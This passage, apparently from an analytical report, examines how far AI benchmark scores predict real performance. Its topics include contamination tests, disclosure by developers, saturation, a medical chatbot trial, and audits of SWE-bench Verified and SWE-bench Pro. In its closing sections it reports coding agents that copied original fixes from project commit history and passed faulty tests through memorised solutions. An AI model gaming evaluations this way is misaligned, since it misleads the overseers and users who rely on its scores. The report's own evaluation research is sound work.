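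The patient chatbot's company should be especially careful with a negative result. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions in all seven. Positive results need care as well. The method flags a dataset when the *p*-value is below 0.1, so even a perfectly calibrated test would wrongly flag one clean benchmark in ten. Across ten independent clean benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

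$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that "statistical auditing cannot yet fully replace transparent data provenance". They still consider LLM Dataset Inference usable when the comparison items are truly unseen and very similar to the suspect ones. A benchmark's makers could provide such items by holding back a random portion before publishing the rest, but it is too late to do this for MMLU-Pro's old health questions.

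### Writing new questions

The company can at least use a parallel test, which requires only the model's answers. Clinicians would write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. If the model does clearly worse on them, contamination is a likely explanation, as it was when models scored lower on new problems modelled on GSM8K.

The new test has to be fairly large. Take the model from the formula, which scores 67 percent on 1,000 old questions and 60 percent on new ones. With *n* new questions, the 95 percent margin on the gap is

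$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{1000} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{n}}.$$

With 200 new questions the margin is 7.4 points, so the 7-point gap could be chance. With 500 it falls to 5.2 points.

The clinicians also have to make the new questions as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to judge by reading them. They can check this by giving both sets to a model whose training data ended before the old questions appeared. If that model scores lower on the new set, the difference isn't due to contamination. For questions as old as MMLU's, though, such a model might be too weak for the comparison to be informative.

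Anthropic has combined a search of its training data with a parallel test, according to an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that is also called *Benchmark Contamination*. The company found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, there. People then altered 100 of the questions or their images. All three models tested, including two from other developers, did slightly better on the altered versions, and Anthropic decided to report its CharXiv score. It also found a large share of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, but left that benchmark out because it couldn't make equally difficult versions of the questions.

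That seems a sensible way to handle the two cases. The CharXiv result shows that finding a test in the training data doesn't establish that it raised the score. But the altered questions may have been a little easier than the originals, which would hide some memorisation.

A parallel test can also be too similar to the original. If training on one benchmark's items improves a model's performance on everything in the same style, as Spiesberger and colleagues found, it will also raise the score on new questions in that style, and the gap between the two scores will be too small. To address this, the company could have clinicians write a second set of questions in the words patients use. A lower score on these could have several causes, but all of them would matter to the company.

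### What developers could disclose, and what they do

A model's developer could answer most of these questions directly. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on AI models that read microscope images of tissue, proposes that developers list every dataset used in training, report how much each one overlaps with the benchmark, and give accuracy separately for clean and contaminated items. For medical images, the overlap would include images from the same patient or the same hospital, which would catch some related material that a search for exact copies misses.

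The second and third disclosures don't require a developer to publish any training data. A developer could report that it found 20 percent of a benchmark's items in its training data, and that the model's accuracy was 95 percent on those items and 60 percent on the rest, without revealing where it found them. Readers could then put these figures into the formula. They would still have to trust the developer's search and know whether it covered paraphrases.

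Developers currently disclose far less. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria on initial training. None met the criterion on overlap between training and test data, though some developers reported overlap for a few selected benchmarks. Fourteen of the releases came with enough data or information for outsiders to reproduce the training data, which can help them find errors like the one with ZebraLogic. All 41 were models that anyone can download, so the audit didn't cover models available only through a company's servers.

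Newer releases weren't reliably better documented. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the total score fell 11 times and rose six times.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models, including commercial ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing.

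The summaries that exist would do little to help the patient chatbot's company. None named the websites the developer had crawled, although the template calls for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. With the version, the company could search that part of the archive for MMLU's health questions, but it still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered them out.

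Anthropic's September 2026 system card is similarly general. Its section on training data describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names the company's web crawler but none of the datasets.

Reports of benchmark scores seldom state whether the test items were in the training data. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations for such a statement. Of the 38 documents included, 5 percent gave a full statement and another 16 percent mentioned the subject without enough detail. The coders agreed only moderately on this question, but even a generous reading would find no mention of the subject in most of the documents.

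Angulo and colleagues propose a form to accompany each published score. An entry can be "unknown" if it comes with a reason, such as that nobody could find out, that nobody checked, or that someone knows and won't say. For MMLU-Pro's health questions, the company would have to write "unknown". It could then ask the model's developer to search the training data for those questions and report the model's accuracy separately on the ones it found and on the rest. If the developer has already searched but won't share the result, the company should record the reason as "withheld".

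## Comparing benchmark scores with performance in the intended use

If the developer searches its training data and finds no trace of MMLU-Pro's health questions, it has better reason to believe the score. But it still doesn't know whether models with higher scores give patients better advice, and the benchmark's documentation can't show this. Somebody has to compare the scores with other measurements, and each kind of comparison needs different data.

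| Comparison | What the evaluator needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent: other tests of the same phenomenon | The same models' scores on those tests | The tests may agree because they share a format |
| Discriminant: tests of other phenomena | The same models' scores on those tests | Better models tend to do better on everything |
| Predictive: an outcome outside the test | Scores for many models, and a measure of how well each did the job | Newer models may be better at both |
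| Trial with users | People assigned at random to work with or without the model, and a record of what they decide | The participants may differ from the eventual users |

### Agreement with other benchmarks

The first two comparisons are the cheapest, because they need only models and benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies them to the rankings of 53 models. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark matched its rank on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the reasoning ranks should have matched each other more closely. A company that wants a model to reason about symptoms therefore can't rely on a benchmark's label to know whether it tests reasoning or recall.

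Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. This could be because some of the benchmarks are poor or because their makers had different kinds of bias in mind.

Agreement between two tests doesn't always show that they measure the same thing. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than testing the same phenomenon did. Two tests may agree, for example, because both use a language model as judge.

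The researcher who chose BBQ to find out whether an assistant relies on stereotypes may partly be measuring how well it reasons. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. A model that picks the man as the stronger of two gym-goers when it should answer "unknown" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ's separate bias score can help distinguish these explanations, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* notes that developers more commonly report accuracy.

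The work took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. The researchers released their data, so the maker of a new benchmark could repeat the analysis with much less computing by running some of the same models on the new benchmark.

### Separating abilities from size and age

Those comparisons don't remove general ability, which raises scores on almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate it out using 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on matters such as logic, dates and sarcasm. Kearns calls the method the structured capabilities model:

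$$B' = L\,[w \log n] + E$$

*B′* holds the models' scores, converted to a scale that accounts for lucky guesses and the flattening of scores near the top. *n* is the number of parameters in each model, *w* is how strongly size affects each underlying ability, and *L* is how much each subtask depends on each ability. *E* is whatever is left over, including measurement error.

An ordinary factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced one dominant factor. It explained 72 percent of the variation the subtasks shared and rose with model size. The structured model produced three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns associates the first with counting and simple parsing, the second with reasoning steps and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third with keeping track of changes over many steps.

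Kearns credits the improvement to treating size separately. But a version that converted the scores and left size out found nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the conversion seems to account for most of the split in the dominant factor. Including size did improve the fit for the model's complexity.

The structured model also had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting a subtask it hadn't seen (1.16 against 1.47). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a single subtask accounts for about 70 percent of it. All the subtasks consist of multiple-choice questions from one benchmark. The thesis therefore gives stronger evidence that one score can mix several skills than it does that any of those skills matters in a real job.

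Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish the models' sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead, with scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. Among the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, the main factor in the scores was higher for later releases, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor.

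The work-like benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. An average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variation in a work-like benchmark's scores, and a more detailed summary of the same scores explained 81 percent. That small gain disappeared with some prediction methods. The 77 percent somewhat overstates how well academic tests predict work-like scores, because the other 11 always included the remaining work-like benchmarks. Zhu didn't compare any of the scores with performance in actual work.

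### Predicting an outcome

To test prediction properly, the patient chatbot's company would need several models' benchmark scores and a measure of how well each model had advised patients. It would need quite a few models. If the correlation *r* between scores and outcomes is 0.8 across *n* = 10 independent models, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{atanh}(0.8) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{10-3}}\right),$$

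or 0.34 to 0.95. The benchmark could be an excellent predictor or a fairly weak one. Ten models from three developers would leave even more doubt, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

The models should also come from roughly the same period. Newer models tend to do better on both benchmarks and real work, so across three years of releases, almost any benchmark will correlate with performance in almost any job. A company choosing between this month's models needs to know whether the benchmark predicts how differently those models will perform in its own use.

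For the same reason, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on common-sense tests, examines whether a benchmark adds information beyond general indicators of ability. If an overall index of ability predicts patient outcomes as well as a medical benchmark does, the medical benchmark doesn't help the company choose.

An easier version of the test holds back some of the benchmark's own scenarios and checks whether the ranking stays the same on them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) rates this as the weakest test of prediction for AI agents, and treats a failure as strong evidence against the benchmark but a pass as uninformative. For example, a random half of MMLU-Pro is much more like the other half than like the questions a worried patient would ask, so getting the same ranking on both halves doesn't show that the ranking would hold with patients.

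### When the leading models score the same

A benchmark can't predict differences between models if they all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart reliably. They judged 29 of 60 language benchmarks to be highly saturated, using an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise:

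$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

On a test of 1,000 items where the best model scores 97 percent and the fifth-best 95 percent, the index is 0.85, which counts as high. The usual standard error formula divides by the number of items, *n*, but this one divides by the square root of *n*, as if the test had only 32 items. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Dividing by the full 1,000 lowers the index to 0.005, which counts as very low.

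With the full test sizes applied to the study's own data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from least to most saturated changed little. The order is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, but the simple trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

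MMLU has reached saturation, with several leading models scoring above 90 percent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it, but warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may drop a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost or positioning.

If every leading model passes a valid test that covers a task well, the test is saturated, but the models can probably do the task. For example, the company would want every candidate to pass a test of obvious heart attacks. It couldn't use that test to choose between them, but it would reject any later model that failed.

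### From 95 percent to 34 percent

The medical study led by Andrew Bean was a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Members of the public had to identify a condition and choose a level of care, some with a language model and some without. Raman and colleagues filled in their form for the study's benchmark, and they also use the study's results to examine why benchmark scores and real performance differ.

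When the models received complete information in a single message, they identified the condition in 95 percent of cases and the right level of care in 56 percent. When people talked to the models and then decided for themselves, they identified the condition in 34 percent of cases and the right level of care in 44 percent, which was no better than people did without a model.

The patient chatbot is meant to choose the level of care, so the less dramatic pair of figures matters more to the company. A model that chooses correctly 56 percent of the time under ideal conditions has failed before any patient uses it. A company that looked only at the 95 percent figure would have missed this failure.

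Raman and colleagues split the 61-point drop in diagnosis by changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Drop | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians write the case, in one message | 95% | | The benchmark |
| Patients write the message | 83% | 12 points | A sample of patients' messages |
| Patients and the model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 points | Records of real conversations |
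| Patients reach their own conclusion | 34% | 30 points | Records of what patients decide |

A better benchmark could account for the first two drops. If it used patients' wording and allowed several messages, the models would score about 64 percent. That score would reflect performance in the intended use more accurately, but it would still be nearly twice the 34 percent that people achieved.

The last 30 points come from subtraction, so they include the effects of any other differences between the conversations and the trial. Raman and colleagues attribute all 30 points to outcome assumptions, which rewriting the items cannot test.

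The size of each share also depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this for the individual shares, but say that the total for the first two is the same in any order. That is true only if the patients' decisions come last. In that position, they lower the score from 64 to 34 percent, which keeps 53 percent of the correct answers. If each step always removes the same fraction of the remaining correct answers, putting the patients' decisions first would lower the score from 95 to about 50 percent, leaving a smaller drop for the other two steps.

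| Order | Patients' wording | Several messages | Patients' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' decisions last | 12 points | 19 points | 30 points |
| Patients' decisions first | 6 points | 10 points | 45 points |

Both rows add up to 61. A better benchmark could account for half of the gap in the first row and about a quarter in the second. The true effects may not combine this way, and researchers would have to test the conditions in different combinations to find out. The company shouldn't use the shares to divide its budget. The study does establish that both the model's performance in conversation and the patients' decisions need checking.

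### Simulated users

A benchmark that tests conversations of several messages needs someone to play the patient. Many benchmarks for AI agents use another language model for that role, which is cheap but makes the test easier.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The same agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent of the time with simulated customers.

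The simulators gave too much information upfront. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a person would typically give a first name and say they needed help with a return. A simulated patient like this would mention straight away that the pain had spread to their arm, so the company would not learn whether its chatbot asks about that.

The company can't correct for this by subtracting 14 points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulation overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic at simulating customers.

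People also disagreed with the automatic scoring. They judged that 71 percent of the conversations scored as failures were successful, and that a third of those scored as passes were failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement reflects known faults in τ-bench's scoring, but customers can also misjudge success. For example, a customer may be happy with a refund that the airline's rules forbid.

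### Trials with different users

Language models with strong benchmark scores also gave novices no clear benefit in a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading language models. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

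Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models did tend to get further through the steps, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were no help. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025.

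Other users have benefited a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which facts to give a model and which answers to doubt, though the trials also used different cases. A trial with students therefore can't replace one with patients. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence for clinicians as limited and mixed.

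The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of users. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and others of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions after using a language model, and they liked the notes it helped produce. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown.

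### Staged evaluation

Trials like these are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions and published their results six months after the last one. If a company ran a trial like this for every release, it would often have replaced the model before it published the results.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. It preserves 92.1 percent of the rankings between pairs of models if errors of up to five points don't count. This saves money on benchmarks but can't replace testing with patients, because it predicts only other benchmark scores.

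Simulated trial participants don't solve the problem either. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on data from a pilot matched how often each outcome occurred, but estimated the treatment's effect no better than forecasts made without any model.

Raman and colleagues answer the cost objection with staged evaluation, in which each stage decides whether the next is worth paying for. For the patient chatbot, it would go like this:

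1. Run the benchmark, and compare its assumptions with the intended use.
2. Collect a sample of patients' own messages and conversations.
3. Measure how much worse the model does on them, and improve it if the drop is large.
4. List what must be true of patients' behaviour, look for existing evidence, and rank what remains by how much harm a wrong assumption could do.
5. Run a behavioural study or a randomised trial on the most important of these.

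Many candidates would fail before the fifth stage. The models in Bean's study would have failed the first, given how often they chose the wrong level of care. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar way to save effort when testing agents, using simulators for the broad comparison and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The evaluator then reports whether the ranking stayed the same.

A model that scores 44 percent both on a realistic benchmark and with patients has no gap between evaluation and deployment, but nobody should launch it. Raman and colleagues' rule, which treats deployment as safe once the remaining gap is small enough, therefore needs a correction. The company also has to apply its own limit of fewer than 1 missed emergency in 100.

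The company may not need a new trial for every model, because how patients treat advice probably changes more slowly than the models do. If a new model diagnosed 80 percent of cases correctly in conversation and patients still kept 53 percent of its correct diagnoses, about 42.5 percent of patients would end up with the right one, up from 34 percent. This is a rough forecast, since a model that explains itself better might also persuade more people. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement, the company would need a trial with about 510 people in each of two groups. A major change to the chatbot's design or its users would be a good reason to pay for one.

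Evidence that is easier to gather is enough when it rules a model out, or when the company only wants a shortlist. It may also be enough when mistakes do little harm and somebody will catch them. Raman and colleagues make a broader exception for coding, where they consider benchmarks representative of deployment because a computer can run the code a model writes. The tests still have to catch bad code.

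## A full check worked through on two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, scored by running tests on the code a model writes. From August 2024, AI developers widely used it to track how well their newest models could do software engineering on their own.

Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 public Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some came with the original fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. The changed code must pass them all.

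### What a reader could learn in 2024

The phrase "software engineering on their own" is too vague to disprove with documentation. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a more specific use: OpenAI wanted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. In that framework, the ability to do programming work without help is a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomous models. The tasks therefore need to resemble a professional's work, and OpenAI would use the results to decide whether a new model has moved closer to that level.

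Several facts in the same document conflict with this use. All the code is Python. An experienced engineer could finish 196 of the tasks in under 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. Reviewers had also removed tasks with unclear descriptions, although, as the research group Epoch AI has pointed out, working out what a vague request means is part of the job. Anyone could also have measured the size of the fixes. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) later did so in *SWE-Bench Pro* and counted 161 tasks that needed changes to only one or two lines. A careful reader in 2024 would have narrowed the claim to fixing small, clearly described problems in well-known Python projects.

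For that narrower claim, the documentation was unusually good. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each one. It dropped any problem if at least one reviewer found a severe fault in the description or the tests. This removed 68.3 percent of the problems, and OpenAI took the final 500 from the rest. It published the instructions to reviewers and every rating. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose within each level of difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

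OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. A SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search files and run commands. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent, depending on the scaffold.

### Eighty-two faulty tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any fault they found. They judged that 59.4 percent had material faults. That is a share of the audited tasks, and the share of the whole benchmark is much smaller:

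$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82, \qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%.$$

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, they checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had various other problems.

The 16.4 percent is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 regularly passed those, their tests are unlikely to reject every correct solution, but they could still accept wrong ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of tasks were invalid, and noted that a looser standard would put the figure near 5 percent.

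If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent when OpenAI published the audit, so there was little room left to measure further improvement.

It is surprising that so many faults got past three reviewers. Suppose that all of the roughly 1,160 problems the reviewers rejected in 2024 really were faulty, and that 16.4 percent of the 539 they passed were faulty too, which is about 88. If each reviewer independently missed a share *m* of the faults, then

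$$m^3 = \frac{88}{1160 + 88}, \quad \text{so} \quad m \approx 0.41.$$

If some of the rejected problems were sound, as OpenAI expected, *m* would have to be even higher. Trained engineers could miss that many faults, but it seems more likely that some faults were hard for anyone to see from the material they were given. If so, a fourth reviewer wouldn't have helped much.

### One issue in the description, three in the tests

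The task sympy-18199 has a fault of this kind. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

meaning that *x<sup>n</sup>* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task description reports that the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. With *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, for example, 0 is a root but the function doesn't return it.

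The description is clear, and models often fixed the bug it describes but then failed the tests. They failed because the tests cover three issues, while the description was copied from only one of them. The original pull request, the programmer's proposal to change SymPy's code, lists all three as issues it fixes.

Tracing the task to its source reveals this, which reading the description more carefully wouldn't have done. The pull request was already public in 2024. For all 500 tasks, a program could have compared the issues listed in the pull request with those in the task description and sent the mismatches to an engineer.

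Tracing the source wouldn't have caught every fault. In pylint-4551, the description and the tests concern the same issue, but the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail the tests. Someone has to read the tests, or run a correct solution that differs from the original, to find this fault.

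The official SWE-bench page was slow to reflect the audit. In June 2026, it still described a review to ensure that descriptions were clear, tests correct and tasks solvable. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses the 484 tasks that work on its own systems.

### What the models remembered

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change that fixed a bug in Django, a web framework. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score.

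Memory is especially useful when the tests are faulty. One Django task requires an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 reasoned that this option might have been added in Django 4.1. A model that followed only the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, about as much as the best reported score had risen in the previous six months.

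Three later studies come closer to measuring the problem. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed tasks whose fix was still in the project's public code when a model's training data ended. The ten best submissions on the leaderboard then scored lower by up to 11.8 percent of their original scores, a fall from 70.4 to 62.1 percent.

Part of that drop comes from a harder mix of tasks rather than from memory. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8 percent of the benchmark but 14 percent of the remaining tasks. If the submission with the largest drop had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to 67.3 percent, which accounts for about 3 of the 8 points it lost. For the top submission, the mix accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points.

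Wu and colleagues also report drops of more than 20 percent on the tasks that take one to four hours, but only 25 of those tasks remained for most submissions. With six successes out of 25, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 11 to 43 percent, so these drops are very uncertain.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the tasks by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks. The same changes didn't lower scores on tasks newer than the models, so the disguise doesn't seem to make tasks harder.

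This is the strongest evidence that familiarity raises scores, but a model can be familiar with Django without remembering a particular fix. For a company whose code no model has seen, the lower score is probably the better guide.

The third study found no clear effect. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired benchmark tasks with similar fixes that came from the same projects but weren't in SWE-bench, then prompted models to name the files that needed changing. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71 percent of the benchmark tasks and 61 percent of the others, but with 100 pairs the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −3 to +23 points. The comparison fixes were public too, so the model may have been trained on both.

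An experiment would need about 345 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Screening out descriptions that gave the answer away removed half of the original pairs, so at that rate even all 500 tasks would yield only about 250. The benchmark may be too small for this method.

These results don't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that removing suspect tasks lowered a 2023 model's score by 42.5 percent but a 2025 model's by 5.2 percent, and they think the leaderboard still reflects real progress. Both could be partly right if early scores were more inflated overall, while the last few points separating leading models come from tasks that are hard to pass without having seen the fix.

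### A successor designed to resist contamination

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data and evaluation company Scale AI had released the previous September. The Center for AI Safety also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard for monitoring AI progress, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro with contamination in mind. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and fall into three sets:

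| Set | Tasks | Source | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scores only |

The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Scale Labs calls the result "Non-Contamination by Design" on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page. But a licence can't show whether a developer's web crawler collected the code anyway. The claim was a prediction about other companies' behaviour, which nobody could have confirmed from the benchmark's documentation. Only the commercial set relied on the code being private.

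SWE-bench Pro also addresses the problem of hidden requirements. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests call. This makes scoring fairer but leaves the model less to work out for itself, which is a drawback for the use in question and one that readers could see at release. The tasks are also larger, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files.

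The commercial set gives a rough indication of how models perform on unfamiliar code. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8 percent on it and GPT-5 scored 14.9 percent, compared with about 23 percent for both on the public set. The difference could come from contamination in the public set or from harder code in the commercial one, and these scores can't separate the two.

### The recommendation withdrawn

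OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it. It found some cases, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI did not fully audit the tasks until five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

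An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description called for a single space while the hidden test expected two.

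These percentages are of the full public set, so the comparable figure is 16.4 percent, not 59.4. Even then, SWE-bench Pro isn't necessarily twice as bad, because the February audit looked only at tasks that one model kept failing, whereas the July audit also looked for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers considered such tests the main problem in 9.4 percent of the public tasks.

OpenAI also notes that the leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of that rise may come from how people ran the tests. The 23.3 percent figure matches GPT-5's launch score on Scale Labs' page, but the leaderboard on the same page lists GPT-5 with high reasoning effort at 41.8 percent. The leaderboard mixes runs limited to 50 steps and a fixed budget with runs that had up to 250 steps and no budget limit. Measured from 41.8 percent, the rise is 38.5 points instead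 of 57.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found problems before OpenAI did. In May, it tested ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the results. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected 24 percent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones. If those rates held for the whole public set, a model that solved every task would score about 76 percent, below the 80.3 percent that OpenAI reported. Either the small sample was unrepresentative, the judge made mistakes, or some models passed faulty tests because they knew or found the original fix.

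There is good evidence that models were finding existing fixes. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. The Decoder reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. This could have changed which of the two a company chose if it relied on that index. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch, with hand-written tests and no internet access.

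### The makers' repair

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired public set in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents and 23 engineers reviewed the 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. When an engineer changed a description to fix a confirmed fault, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version and pass the hidden tests.

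Of the 480 tasks repaired or discarded, 212 had hidden requirements, contradictory or revealing descriptions, or inadequate tests. Those 212 are 29 percent of the public set, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30 percent for similar faults, though the two reviews may not have picked the same tasks. The full 480 are 66 percent of the public set because they also include 247 tasks that mainly had problems with the scoring software or the computer setup, and 21 with miscellaneous changes.

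Dan and colleagues also found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up nearly 16 percent of the public set, a bigger effect than any of the contamination studies found for recent models on SWE-bench Verified. The new version lets models connect only to the server that runs them, and it tests each solution on a clean copy of the project.

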